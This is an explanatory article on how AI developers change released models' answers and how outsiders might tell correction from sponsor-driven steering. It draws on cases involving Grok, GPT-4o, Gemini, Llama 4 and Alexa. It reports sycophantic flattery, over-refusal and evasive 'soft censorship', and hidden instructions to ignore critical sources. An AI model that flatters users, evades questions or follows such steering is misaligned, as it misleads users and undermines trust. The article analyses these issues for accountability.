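# How outsiders can tell error correction from sponsor-driven steering when AI models are retrained

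## How can a developer change a released model's answers?

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok run on large language models, programs that produce text from patterns learned in very large collections of writing. After releasing a model, developers continue to fix its mistakes, adjust its tone and sometimes change its answers on contested subjects. Some changes make answers more accurate and others bring them closer to the views of someone with power over the company, but users usually see only that the answer is different.

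On 10 July 2025 a user of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation. The Latin Times reported that Grok named misinformation and cited the World Economic Forum's Global Risks Report among its sources. Musk called this an "idiotic response", according to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers*, and promised to fix it by morning. Grok's new answer to the same question was "low fertility rates". WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) notes that this is in line with Musk's own position. Although the complaint, the promise and the new answer were all public, nobody could work out from the two answers alone how xAI had made the change.

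Musk is an example of a sponsor, meaning an owner, funder, government, advertiser or large customer with power over a developer and an interest in what its model says. A government can even run the chatbot itself. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports that the assistant on a new US government website contradicted President Trump on the 2020 election, climate change and term limits, and that the White House then made it stop answering some political questions. Paying customers have a more commercial interest. For example, a retailer that advertises in a chatbot would presumably like it to recommend the retailer's products.

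A developer can change a released model's answers in several ways, whoever wants the change. It can retrain the model, which alters the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. It can also leave the weights alone and edit the software around them. Any such change is a post-launch edit. In the table, the speeds for a retrained model and a system prompt come from timings OpenAI has published, and the other speeds are estimates based on how the software works.

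| Place of the edit | Speed and cost | How far the effect spreads | Trace for an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further post-training | Slow and costly: new training, then tests | Potentially every answer, including on subjects nobody meant to touch | A new version name or a short release note, sometimes neither |
| System prompt | Hours; a few lines of text | Every conversation that uses the prompt, more on some topics than others | The text itself, if the developer publishes it or a user extracts it |
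| Search sources | Fast once an index exists | Only answers that draw on a search | Links in the answer, but seldom the rule that selected them |
| Filters | Fast to adjust, slower to build | Only requests or answers that match | A refusal or a notice |
| Routing to another model | Immediate, message by message | Only the messages the router picks out | A label, if the developer shows one |

### Retraining the model

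Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text, which gives it knowledge and fluency but doesn't teach it to answer questions. A model at this stage is likely to follow "What is the capital of France?" with another question about Germany, an example from Timoneda's *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026). Post-training then turns the model into an assistant with particular habits and values.

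Developers first show the model prompts paired with good responses, and it learns to respond in the same way to new prompts. Timoneda cites research in which about 13,000 pairs, or even 1,000, were enough. Next, the model writes several answers to one prompt, typically between four and nine, and human raters rank them from best to worst. The developer uses many of these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers raters will prefer. The developer then adjusts the main model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers now also use AI models as raters, because that is cheaper at scale.

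A developer can change a model's opinions through the guidelines it gives raters, without writing any opinion into the model. Suppose it instructs raters to prefer answers on abortion that set out both positions. Raters rank those answers first, the reward model learns to score them highly, and the retrained model gives balanced answers on abortion. The model may well do the same on euthanasia, although no rater saw a question about it. If the developer instead instructs raters to prefer answers that take a side, the same procedure produces a model that takes a side.

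The guidelines can't avoid value judgments. Their writers must separate questions of fact from questions of opinion, as Timoneda points out, and decide which viewpoints the model should take seriously and what it should do when a user disagrees. Developers publish some of these decisions in behaviour specifications, which describe how their models should act. Raters then add their own judgments. A developer with no sponsor to please would still face all of these choices, so a value judgment in the guidelines is weak evidence of steering.

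An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, shows that retraining can have effects far from those intended. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a release, completed on 25 April 2025, that combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users, though some expert testers had said that it felt slightly off.

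If OpenAI's account is right, a model's answers moved a long way towards pleasing its users without anyone having chosen that result. Answers could move towards pleasing a sponsor in the same way, so such a shift doesn't by itself show that somebody ordered it.

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year since its launch, about one every ten weeks. Rolling back this update was quicker because the older version already existed, but the full rollback still took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had contained too little information.

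### Editing the software around the model

Before that rollback, OpenAI reduced much of the damage with a faster fix. Late on the Sunday after the release, it edited the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before every conversation and that users usually don't see. A system prompt is ordinary text, so an edit takes almost no work and is just as easy to reverse. However, it gives the developer less control over the model than retraining does. The New York Times tested successive Grok prompts on a set of political questions, and The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that answers moved right on government and the economy while those on abortion and discrimination still leaned left.

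Outsiders get their best view of this kind of edit when a developer publishes the prompt, but that view is partial. Anthropic's *System prompts* page has dated entries for the Claude apps' prompt. For current models, it includes only one version, used in some chats with web search turned off. Anthropic doesn't publish the versions used in chats with web search.

A developer can also change a model's answers through search. When a chatbot looks things up before answering, its answer depends heavily on what it finds, so whoever controls the pool of sources can change the answer without changing the weights. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, in November 2026 the company released healthcare configurations of its models that search a dedicated index of medical sources. That restriction presumably makes clinical answers more reliable, but a sponsor could use the same mechanism to exclude certain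 newspapers. Sources can also distort answers without anyone planning it. In July 2025, Grok 4 searched for Musk's posts on X when asked what it "thought" about a controversial subject. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI stopped this by adding a line to the system prompt. This visible edit to the prompt changed how the model searched.

A developer can change a model's answers by filtering what goes into the model or what comes out. A classifier, a smaller program that sorts text into categories, can block a request before the model receives it, and an output filter can alter or withhold the answer. Anthropic runs such classifiers on every request to Claude Opus 5 and 5.5. They check everything the model reads, including the user's message, files and search results, so material that the user never typed can trigger one. Filters are poorly suited to changing an opinion, but they can block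 a subject quite precisely. Timoneda cites a study by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused 90 percent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19 percent in English. An outsider can easily measure this gap, but it is much harder to tell whether a filter, a prompt or the training produced it.

Finally, the developer can send the message to a different model. In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a router that sent emotional or sensitive messages in ChatGPT to models it considered better suited to them. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch applied to single messages and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). Users got no other notice. The Decoder described a user's technical review in which even harmless personal messages often went to the stricter model. A user whose message was rerouted might conclude that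 the usual model was now answering differently, when another model had written the reply.

The developer decides how much of this an outsider can see. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that quietly weakened its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page safety document. AI researchers protested within hours. Anthropic soon told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would visibly fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8, and that software developers would receive a reason. Anthropic now shows a notice for switches of this kind and labels the answer with the model that produced it.

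Companies that resell access to other firms' models have a financial motive to silently substitute cheaper ones. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites measurements of silent downgrades in this market. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes the substitution as "invisible in any single response" if the seller diverts only a fraction of requests.

### Which model is an outsider testing?

Most people use a consumer product, such as the ChatGPT app. Researchers often use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send the model thousands of questions and collect the answers. The API usually leaves out the consumer product's system prompt, so its answers reflect the weights more directly but are less like what the public reads. According to The Decoder, xAI's business version of Grok, which ran without the public version's political instructions, gave much more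 neutral answers to the New York Times's questions.

An auditor who tests a model only through the API can find a small decline where users of the app get a clear improvement. Anthropic (2026) tests its models on 1,350 pairs of political requests, each pair asking for the same thing from opposite sides, and has another Claude model grade the answers. Through the API, the share of answers that acknowledged other points of view fell from 45.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.5. In the Claude app, where a system prompt asks for even-handed engagement, it rose from 52.9 to 60.2 percent.

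A model's name can also stay the same while the model behind it changes. Some names refer to a fixed version, or snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that the company never updates the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID such as claude-sonnet-4-6. Other names are pointers, such as claude-sonnet-4-5, which points to the most recent dated snapshot of that model. OpenAI's chat-latest, which points to the current ChatGPT model, switched to a new version on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. OpenAI lists no dated snapshot for it that a researcher could keep using.

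A product name in ChatGPT can stay the same while the model behind it changes. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two updates to "GPT-5.3 Instant" in March 2026, on the 3rd and the 16th, neither of which changed the name. OpenAI can also change a model's settings without renaming it. On 10 January 2026 it shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a problem, and accidentally lowered the "Extended" setting as well. It restored that setting on 4 February.

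A fixed name is the better basis for a test, but it doesn't fix everything that affects a model's answers. Anthropic warns that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which selects each next word from the model's candidates, can all change while the weights stay the same. The company says that if a stable model suddenly behaves differently, an infrastructure update is the most likely cause.

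### What outsiders usually lack

Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that nobody can explain a change in behaviour by studying the new model alone. They define a shift as a difference between measurements taken before and after an intervention that exceeds a chosen threshold. In their invented example, a medical assistant recommends emergency help in 90 percent of urgent cases before a change to its prompt and in 20 percent afterwards. Someone who tested the assistant only after the change would find the 20 percent but could not tell whether it had ever done better. Yet developers routinely retire old models. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 and the GPT-5.1 models in March, and it stops accepting API requests for a model once the model reaches its API shutdown date. Models with downloadable weights are the exception, since anyone can keep a copy.

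Outsiders also lack the training data, including the examples and rankings that shaped a model's opinions. Anthropic describes the data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Its descriptions for Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 are nearly identical, so they don't help explain why two of these models answer a question differently.

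A developer's internal reasons for a change are the hardest information for outsiders to obtain. In its note on the May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI gave the purpose as better "response style and quality", which could describe almost any edit. Its long explanation of the GPT-4o episode is far more informative, but OpenAI wrote it after the update had failed in public, and outsiders have no records to check it against. Outsiders had an unusual advantage with Grok's answer about Western civilisation, because Grok's owner had complained in public the day before.

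## What separates correcting an error from steering for a sponsor?

The edit to Grok's answer about Western civilisation looks suspicious because Musk had disliked the old answer and promised to change it. The new answer was not absurd in itself. Many people with no connection to Musk worry about low birth rates, and another company's model could give the same answer without anyone suspecting interference.

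Judging an edit to a model means looking separately at how its answers moved and why the developer moved them. A correction brings answers closer to a standard that doesn't depend on the sponsor's preferences, such as factual accuracy or a rule published beforehand. Steering brings answers closer to a sponsor's views or interests because they are the sponsor's. *Don't Change My View* (2025) raises the concern that people or companies in control of a model could deliberately move it towards an ideology to influence its users. Sponsors can also steer a model for commercial reasons without wanting to persuade anybody. For example, an owner may only want to avoid embarrassment.

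A single edit can both correct an error and steer for a sponsor. Suppose a chatbot wrongly says that its developer's largest investor has a criminal conviction. The investor complains, and the developer fixes the answer the same day, although it has ignored identical mistakes about other people for months. The edit is a correction, since the new answer is more accurate, but it is also steering, since the developer made it because of who complained. An edit can also be neither, like an update that only makes answers longer.

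Outsiders can measure how a model's answers changed after retraining, but they have to infer why. Five criteria help, though each can mislead an auditor who relies on it alone.

### Five criteria and where each one fails

Accuracy on settled questions is the easiest criterion to apply. If a model gave the wrong date for an election and now gives the right one, the edit was a correction, whoever asked for it. But many disputed answers can't be checked against a settled standard. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) contrast whether climate change is occurring, which evidence can settle, with whether to favour carbon taxes, which depends on values.

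A dispute between Meta and the conservative activist Robby Starbuck shows the limits of using accuracy to tell correction from steering. Starbuck sued in April 2025, alleging that the company's chatbot had repeatedly and falsely said he took part in the attack on the US Capitol. Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim* reports that, under the settlement, he became a consultant to Meta on reducing both invented information and political bias. A joint statement quoted by KION also mentioned better accuracy and less "ideological and political bias" in the same sentence. Removing a false claim about Starbuck is plainly a correction, but he might also recommend changes to answers on contested political questions, and accuracy alone can't determine whether those changes are corrections or steering.

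Those answers need to be compared across mirror-image questions, which make the same request about opposing sides. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) built such pairs from subjects like Obama and Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 wrote a long, sweeping criticism of Christianity but declined to attack Islam as a whole and instead gave a shorter criticism of particular laws and movements. A reader could defend either answer alone, so the unequal treatment is visible only when the two are compared.

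Unequal treatment can still have an innocent cause. In September 2024 Amazon's voice assistant Alexa refused to give reasons to vote for Donald Trump but gave reasons to vote for Kamala Harris. A Trump spokesman accused Amazon of election interference. A source quoted in Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa's pro-Harris responses weren't pre-programmed* said Amazon had told congressional staff that it had written manual refusals for questions about Trump and Joe Biden but not yet for Harris, who had only recently replaced Biden. Between 21 July and 2 September, users had asked for reasons to vote for Trump 14,000 times and for Harris 225 times. According to internal documents described in The Washington Post's *Amazon's Alexa favored Harris over Trump after AI upgrade* (2024), the Harris answer came from software that Amazon had added to make Alexa more accurate. If these accounts are right, Alexa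 clearly failed a mirror-image test even though no one at Amazon had favoured Harris.

*Poli-Bias* (2026) found that some models rejected the premise of a question about an international conflict but analysed the same question when the countries were swapped. Another cause of unequal answers, then, may be that models judge one scenario less plausible, rather than that they prefer a country. Equal treatment can also be a fault when the evidence is unequal. The editorial standards in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) count false equivalence between well-supported and poorly supported claims as a failure of neutrality.

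Outsiders can judge an edit against a rule the developer published beforehand, because nobody chose that rule to fit the result. If the rule is that a model shouldn't flatter users, and an edit reduces flattery, the edit has a good reason that doesn't depend on a sponsor. But a published rule isn't enough, because a sponsor can write rules too. If xAI had announced in June 2025 that Grok should treat low fertility as the greatest threat to the West, the July edit would have followed a published rule and still been steering, because the rule came from the owner's opinion. An auditor therefore has to check where a rule came from and whether it is specific enough that some edits would break it.

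Disclosure helps because when a developer states the purpose of an edit, others can check that claim. But it doesn't separate honest edits from dishonest ones. OpenAI says it didn't announce the flattering GPT-4o update only because it misjudged the update's effects, and a developer could announce that it was changing a model to please its owner.

In the reversal test, an auditor asks whether the developer would have made the same edit, given the same error and evidence, if the sponsor had benefited from the old answer. If the developer probably would have, the sponsor's interest doesn't explain the edit. In the investor example, the developer would probably have left the mistake alone, so the edit fails the test even though it made the answer true.

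Nobody can observe that imaginary case, so outsiders look for real errors that point the other way. For a fair comparison, the errors should be similarly hard to fix and similarly publicized. Amazon blocked Alexa's Harris answer within two hours of the video appearing. In October 2023, however, Alexa had repeatedly told users that the 2020 election was stolen, and The Washington Post found that it still struggled to name the winner the following June. The difference in speed alone doesn't show that Amazon hurries when conservatives complain, because the Harris video drew millions of views and adding one missing refusal is probably easier than making a system reliably answer questions about an election.

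Passing the reversal test also doesn't make an edit good. Amazon would presumably have installed its accuracy software whichever candidate it preferred, so that upgrade passes the test. But the upgrade also produced the answer that caused the trouble.

### Which standard should count?

People who disagree about an edit often agree on what happened but weigh these criteria differently. Some people put accuracy first. A truthful model will sometimes please one party more than another, and retraining it to even out the result may make it less truthful. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) accepts part of this argument. It says that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, so a developer that pursues neutrality may have to include misinformation.

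An experiment in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) seems at first to support the accuracy view. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues trained reward models, the scoring models that developers use in post-training, to prefer true statements to false ones. Their four datasets covered subjects such as science and everyday facts, and they removed the little political content they found. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and model size.

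The leftward lean was strong on climate, but also on labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values. On taxes and the death penalty, the right-leaning statements did better. The result therefore doesn't establish that the left is right more often. Fulay and colleagues could not identify the cause, and they warn that the models, which were small by current standards, may have learned quirks of the datasets instead of truth. Still, given this result, a leftward shift after accuracy training is weak evidence that anybody ordered it, and a developer that later reduces the shift isn't necessarily sacrificing truth.

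Others think fair procedure is what counts, at least on questions of value. Stray and colleagues formalize this view. They give each possible answer *y* two scores, s₁(y) and s₂(y), which are its average approval among people on each side of the issue. They discard any answer if another does better with one side and no worse with the other. The neutral answer is the remaining one with the smallest gap, |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|. Without the discarding step, an answer that both sides equally disliked would count as neutral.

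They tested this definition with 7,434 Americans, 20 divisive issues and answers from five companies' models. On a scale from 0 to 1, at least one answer on every issue scored above 0.60 with both sides. The most reliable format gave each side one short paragraph and ended by acknowledging the trade-offs. It averaged 0.68 with the conservative side of an issue and 0.69 with the liberal side. Answers written entirely for one side scored only slightly higher with that side, at 0.74 and 0.75.

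This is good evidence that people who disagree about a policy can agree on what a decent answer looks like. It doesn't show that the answer is true, since both sides might approve of the same comforting falsehood. Stray and colleagues tested only value questions, because they think any definition of neutrality has to deal with differences in values that can't be resolved. They suggest extending the work to factual disputes, where they expect the need to satisfy opponents would encourage accuracy, but they haven't tested this. Some participants rejected balance itself, including one who wrote that there was no place for school vouchers and no second side to consider. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26 percent when the model moved from their own position to the balanced format.

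Defenders of editorial freedom reply that no company owes the public a balanced product. Newspapers have political lines, and readers choose between them. US law gives this position real support. Fisher and colleagues cite the Supreme Court's *NetChoice* ruling, which treated companies' content moderation decisions as protected speech. On this view, an owner may give a model a political line as long as users know about it. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that would break down a model's leanings, such as those on economic and social questions, and list their likely sources, such as the training data and the make-up of the development team.

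The comparison with newspapers has weaknesses. Phan and colleagues note that people often take language models for neutral authorities, while few readers would think that of an opinion page. Fisher and colleagues cite research in which users who knew about a model's bias were influenced by it anyway. Users also need models that differ if they are to have a choice. In tests by Stray and colleagues, the default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama all did better with liberals, and only Grok's were close to even.

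Even if these objections fail, a declared editorial line is still steering, since the answers follow the owner's views because they are the owner's. The defenders' best argument is that such steering can be legitimate, but an auditor can identify steering without settling whether it is legitimate. The declaration must be specific, though. A company that promises "balance" and then moves its model towards the owner's opinions hasn't declared an editorial line.

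Fisher and colleagues argue that full neutrality is impossible. Moderate views are also a political position, so a model can't become neutral by settling halfway between left and right. Staying silent isn't neutral either, because it tends to help the side that is already stronger. Judging neutrality by its consequences requires predictions that nobody can make reliably, and judging it by intent requires knowing what a decision-maker was thinking. Training data and human raters also add biases.

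They conclude that developers should approximate neutrality and be open about the trade-offs. Four of their eight techniques apply to a single answer. The model can refuse, give related information without answering, set out all reasonable views, or take a side and label the bias. Three apply to a whole system, which can treat all users alike, adapt to each user's politics, or come with documentation of its leanings. The last relies on people being able to choose among models with different biases.

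These techniques for approximating neutrality can conflict. A model that treats everyone alike won't adapt to a user's politics, and one that refuses won't set out the reasonable views. When Fisher and colleagues asked older models about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, GPT-4o answered directly in 64.6 percent of cases, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet set out several views in 68.8 percent. A developer could retrain a model from either behavior to the other and call the change more neutral. An auditor should ask which technique the developer had adopted before the edit, because a developer that names one only afterwards can pick whichever suits the result.

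Their argument about intent is a more serious problem for the reversal test, which depends on reasons that outsiders can't see. Outsiders therefore can't be certain, but people often judge reasons from patterns of behaviour, such as a developer repeatedly fixing errors in one direction while leaving similar ones in the other. The test also has a precedent in John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", the idea that people should choose rules without knowing their own position in society. Stray and colleagues use this idea as part of their defence of equal approval, and the reversal test similarly removes the advantage of knowing which answer the sponsor prefers.

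### Three edits under the criteria

Three well-documented edits show different patterns. The table entries are judgments based on public evidence, and those for the reversal test are the least certain.

| Criterion | OpenAI withdraws a GPT-4o update | Google suspends Gemini's images of people | Meta announces a less left-leaning Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on settled questions | Some bearing: the update praised bad ideas | Strong support: some images were historically wrong | No figures given |
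| Mirror-image questions | Little bearing | Some support: Gemini refused some requests for white people | Better by Meta's figures, mixed in outside tests |
| Rule published beforehand | Yes, against flattery | None cited in Google's explanation | Goal stated together with the results |
| Disclosure | Detailed, after the failure | Quick, with little technical detail | Direction declared, test questions unpublished |
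| Reversal test | Probably passes | Probably passes for the error, unclear for the breadth of the response | Doubtful |

OpenAI's withdrawal of its flattering GPT-4o update looks most like a correction, because the company was returning to a public standard: its Model Spec already discouraged flattery. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May 2025 added that no pre-release evaluation had specifically tracked sycophancy, the technical name for this flattery, and that OpenAI had released the update despite testers' doubts because results from trial users were good.

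Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that the update, known internally as HH, stood out in the trial partly because users were more likely to come back to it every day. OpenAI said in its post-mortem that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a discussion channel about sycophancy. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, so outsiders should be cautious about treating even a detailed post-mortem as complete.

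OpenAI's investors benefit when more people use ChatGPT more often. If the company had gained nothing from daily visits, it would have had less reason to release HH and just as much reason to withdraw it. The withdrawal therefore probably passes the reversal test, although public ridicule also gave OpenAI a selfish reason to act. The release looks more like steering towards a commercial interest, even if nobody wanted the model to flatter users. OpenAI's defence is that people return to a product because it is useful, in which case measuring daily visits serves both users and investors.

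The correction was also incomplete. OpenAI went back to a March version called GG, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, included among the updates that had become too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rule against flattery applied to GG too, so it explains why OpenAI moved away from flattery but not why it stopped at GG.

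Google's case involved both a real error and political pressure. Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* (2024) reported that in February 2024 the company's Gemini chatbot produced images of Black founding fathers and a female pope, and of gay couples when users had asked for straight ones. It sometimes declined to depict white people, according to Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’* (2024). On 22 February, Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people, about three weeks after launching the feature.

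Google's explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), gave two causes. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Both faults are plausible side effects of training, and the historical images were wrong by any standard.

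But Google was also under pressure from people with power. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* describes House Republicans promoting the story under the caption "Joe Biden's America" and predicts that the subject will reach a congressional hearing. Eastern Mirror (2024) reported that an Indian government minister raised possible breaches of the country's IT laws. Musk also attacked Google, but he was a critic rather than a sponsor because he had no power over the company.

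The reversal test here is whether Google would have responded the same way if Gemini had drawn medieval African kings as white and the anger had come from the left. Google would probably have stopped those images too, because they would have been just as wrong and embarrassing. It is less clear that it would have acted as quickly or suspended every image of a person, including the accurate ones. The broad suspension also has an innocent explanation, since the tuning affected images of people in general and Google may have had no quick way to turn off only the bad ones.

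A better test would be to check how the feature behaved when it returned. Raghavan set out two standards. A request for a specific person or historical setting should get an accurate picture, while a general request, such as one for football players, may well call for a range of people. Changing only the historical images would correct the error. If Google also made the football players less varied, it would be changing a value judgment, and the political pressure would become a more likely explanation. The original tuning deserves the same scrutiny, because Google defended it by pointing to its users around the world, which is as much a commercial reason as a moral one.

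Meta, by contrast, announced the direction of its change. It released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025 and put it into Meta AI, its assistant in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, so users experienced the new model as a change to an existing product. In *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta asserts that leading models have historically leaned left because of the training data available on the internet. It reported that refusals on debated political and social topics had fallen from 7 percent in Llama 3.3 to below 2 percent, and that unequal refusals were below 1 percent on a set of debated questions. It also reported that Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean about half as often as Llama 3.3, at a rate comparable to Grok's.

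If the older model did treat the two sides unequally, reducing the difference was a correction. Outside measurements suggest that there was a difference and that Meta had not fully removed it. In the study by Stray and colleagues, Llama 4 Maverick's default answers scored 0.59 with the conservative side and 0.70 with the liberal side, while Grok's scored 0.60 and 0.61. This doesn't strictly contradict Meta, because the study used a later version of Grok and measured readers' approval instead of the lean of the text.

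Anthropic's test of even-handedness also put Llama 4 well behind, at 66 percent against 96 percent for Grok 4 and 89 percent for GPT-5, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). Anthropic competes with Meta and used its own model as the grader. When it tried GPT-5 as a second grader, the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't engage with the request. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on how much the grader penalizes evasive answers.

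Meta's motives are more doubtful than the direction of its change. Gizmodo linked the announcement to Mark Zuckerberg's efforts to win favour with the Trump administration. 404 Media objected that Meta had singled out left-leaning bias when much of the research on AI bias concerns discrimination by race, gender and nationality. Meta might have done the same work under a government that liked the old lean, since a company with customers of every political opinion has some reason to reduce any lean. It seems less likely that it would have advertised the result in the same words. The political setting makes it reasonable to suspect steering, despite Meta's openness about the direction. Even if that suspicion is right, Llama 4 was probably a correction by the standard of equal treatment.

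### When a refusal replaces an answer

When a developer replaces an answer with a refusal, accuracy and equal treatment are both poor guides to whether the change corrects an error or serves a sponsor. A refusal makes no factual claim, so it can't be inaccurate, and a model that refuses everyone treats everyone alike. Phan and colleagues found that training a model only for balanced language pushed it towards hedging and refusal, so they added a separate score for how substantively it helped. Any developer under pressure to look neutral could easily train its model to hedge or refuse in the same way.

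When a fix makes an assistant refuse to answer, the answer it used to give matters most. Amazon's fix for Alexa removed an endorsement that broke the company's own policy against favouring a candidate, so it was a correction, though a crude one. The White House's fix for the America.gov assistant made it refuse questions about Trump, including one on the 2020 election that it had answered accurately. That removed information a sponsor disliked, and no check for false statements would detect the change. Fisher and colleagues add that a refusal can do direct harm, for example by keeping members of a minority from learning their rights.

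An auditor also needs to know how refusals are split between the two sides, which the total doesn't show. In *Poli-Bias*, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-122B fully refused 21.1 and 22.2 percent of requests. But GPT-OSS-120B refused just one version of a mirrored pair in 3.8 percent of cases, compared with 18.0 percent for the Qwen model. Refusals can also depend on the user. When *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gave models short biographies of the people asking, Llama models, including Llama 4 Scout, declined the same questions more often for users who appeared conservative. Meta's figure of less than 1 percent for unequal refusals comes from a different test and doesn't rule this out.

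A model can avoid a question while appearing to answer it. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how much of a budget should go to schools and is told only that schools serve children between the ages of 5 and 18. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) distinguishes "hard" censorship, where the model declines to answer, from "soft" censorship, where it answers but leaves things out. If a developer trains a model to decline less often, some refusals may become evasions of this kind, which would lower the published refusal rate without telling users anything more.

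People also disagree about whether fewer refusals are desirable. Jesse Dodge of the Allen Institute for AI told Axios (*Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows*, 2025) that refusals are an important part of making a model usable, and questioned why Meta would advertise having fewer. By contrast, under the standards in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, writing the case for one political position when a user asks for it is neutral, and refusing is a failure. The two views are compatible if Dodge is mainly defending refusals of harmful requests. Meta's figures cover debated political and social topics, but its announcement includes none of the questions or answers behind them. Anyone can download Llama 3.3 and Llama 4, so outsiders can ask both models their own questions and read what replaced the refusals.

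## What do the documented edits to Grok show?

Outsiders know an unusual amount about the edits to Grok. Users extracted some of its instructions, and xAI later published others. Musk complained about Grok's answers on X, which he also owns and where Grok replies in public. The best-documented edits changed the system prompt in 2025.

### Two edits that xAI disowned

The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that within days of its release in February 2025, Grok 3 named Donald Trump first when users asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty, and called its owner, Musk, the biggest spreader of misinformation. xAI quickly added an instruction that stopped Grok from commenting on death penalty cases. On 23 February, users reported another instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

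The death penalty instruction applied to anyone Grok might have named, and xAI would probably have added it if Grok had named Democrats. The misinformation instruction protected only Elon Musk, who owns xAI, and Donald Trump, the president he was then working for. It also made Grok discard evidence without evaluating it, which can make an answer more accurate only by luck. It fails the reversal test, since it is hard to imagine xAI telling Grok to ignore criticism of Musk's opponents.

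xAI didn't defend the instruction. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes the company's cofounder Igor Babuschkin, who said that an employee had added it without asking anyone, that xAI had removed it once users pointed it out and that "Elon was not involved at any point". Babuschkin added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't fully absorbed xAI's culture. When Fortune put the users' question to Grok, it answered that Musk "amplifies disinformation", which fits the claim that xAI had removed the instruction. Nothing public confirms or refutes the rest. Babuschkin also presented the visible prompt as a sign of openness, although, as The Decoder pointed out, the same prompt told Grok never to display it. His explanation was that this line only kept the prompt from slipping into answers by accident.

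By 13 April the answer had changed again. The Decoder found that Grok 2 and Grok 3 both now answered that it was difficult to identify the largest spreader of misinformation, even when it rephrased the question. Their answers also repeated Musk's argument that "misinformation" may just mean disagreement with a mainstream narrative. The Decoder inferred that xAI had changed the answer on purpose. That is plausible, because both models' answers had changed in the same way, but the article identifies no instruction behind the change. The cautious answer is also easier to defend than the February instruction, since people disagree about what counts as misinformation. It would have been useful to test whether Grok's answers had become equally cautious about accusing people Musk dislikes.

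The next edit was much cruder. For several hours on 14 May 2025, Grok answered questions about a baseball player's salary or the renaming of HBO's streaming service with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces a statement in which xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt. According to xAI, the change was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and bypassed the company's review process. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, tighten the review and monitor answers around the clock.

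This edit wasn't a correction by any standard, because the users hadn't asked about South Africa. It matched Musk's interests, however. Philstar (2025) reports that he had accused the country's leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people", and Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that he posted several more similar claims just after the incident. The Trump administration had also admitted dozens of white South Africans as refugees that week.

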